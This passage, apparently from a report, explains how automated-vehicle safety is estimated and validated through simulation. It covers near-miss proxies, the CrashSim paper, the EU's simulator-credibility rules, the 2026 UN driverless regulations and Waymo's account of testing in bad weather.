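Near misses are more common than crashes, so a tester can estimate their rate from fewer trials. Using that rate to estimate the crash rate requires an assumption about how the two are related, and bad weather may change that relation. Both papers from the Nvidia group estimate averages and leave rare, severe outcomes to future work.

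Collecting more driving data helps slowly because crashes and severe near-crashes are extremely scarce, even in datasets that cover tens of millions of miles (*Human Behavior-Informed Crash Scenario Generation with Real-World Crash Priors*, 2026). The paper presents CrashSim, which uses records of real crashes to guide simulated traffic. It argues that existing simulators often leave out the other driver's emergency response and so produce unusually aggressive collisions. A real driver may have prevented some of these crashes by braking, so counting them could make the vehicle look more dangerous than it is.

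### What regulators ask for

*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* sets the approval rules for fully automated vehicles in the EU. It defines an unreasonable risk as one higher than that of a manually driven vehicle in comparable services and situations. Serious crashes are rare among human drivers, so a manufacturer can't use a modest number of real trials to show that its vehicle is no riskier. The regulation's examples of critical scenarios include heavy rain and low sun that dazzles the cameras.

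The regulation lets manufacturers use virtual tests as evidence, but they have to show that the simulator is credible. The 2022 text names five properties to assess:

- what the simulator can do, and the risks of using it
- how well it reproduces the target data
- how sound its data and algorithms are
- what training and experience its users need
- how well it suits the vehicle and its intended operating conditions

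The regulation defines validation as determining how accurately a model represents the real world for its intended use. The manufacturer must document how it validated each model and the threshold it used for acceptance. The assessment also covers the origin of the input data and the uncertainty of the results. The last step is to define the "envelope" within which the simulator can support the approval, which might include dry roads in daylight but not fog.

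Manufacturers must also keep every version of the simulator that produced data for certification, and be able to trace each result to its version. This matters because settings can change between versions, as CARLA's fog setting did by a factor of ten.

The regulation is in force, and the Commission last amended it in March 2026. The amendment added rules for automated valet parking and removed a limit on how many vehicles can be approved, according to Connected Automated Driving's *New EU rules pave the way for large-scale deployment* (2026).

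The UN's forum for vehicle regulations adopted the first global rules for fully driverless systems on June 24, 2026, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026). The rules are not yet in force, but an official quoted in CTV News' *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars* expected them to take effect in January 2027. The forum adopted them under two international agreements. Under one, they form UN Regulation No. 185, and member countries accept one another's vehicle approvals. The other includes the United States, Canada and China.

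The rules under the second agreement require virtual, track and real-road tests, according to a summary in *ADS* (2026) from GlobalAutoRegs, a site that tracks vehicle regulations. They also require a safety case (a documented argument that the system is safe enough) and monitoring after the vehicles go into use. GlobalAutoRegs also records an amendment, proposed two weeks before the vote, that would require manufacturers to document the scope of each simulation toolchain and identify its limitations.

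Assessors can run some of their own confirmatory tests virtually. In an explanation of the draft UN regulation proposed in April 2026, the European Commission said these tests should stay within the toolchain's scope and capability, according to GlobalAutoRegs. Separate UN talks are under way on whether virtual tests could replace physical ones in other vehicle regulations. GlobalAutoRegs lists credibility levels, uncertainties and safety margins among the open questions.

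### One developer's account of bad weather

The robotaxi company Waymo (2022) says it collects weather data with the same sensors its cars use for driving, and uses the data to evaluate and improve its weather simulations. Using the same sensors removes one source of error, because a difference between two cameras can't be mistaken for an effect of the weather. To estimate a failure rate from these recordings, the company would still need matched trials in each kind of weather, with the results weighted by how often its cars drive in it.

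Waymo says in *Creating an all-weather Driver* (2025) that its system handles rain, fog, sandstorms and freezing temperatures, and that it systematically validated the system for these conditions. It also describes a four-step method for extending the system to snow, which begins with studying the range of conditions that "snow" covers. These are Waymo's own claims about its product. Smart Cities Dive reports that Waymo tested vehicles over a winter in upstate New York, Michigan and the Sierra Nevada, and that a spokesperson said its cars would pause in snowfall for the immediate future.
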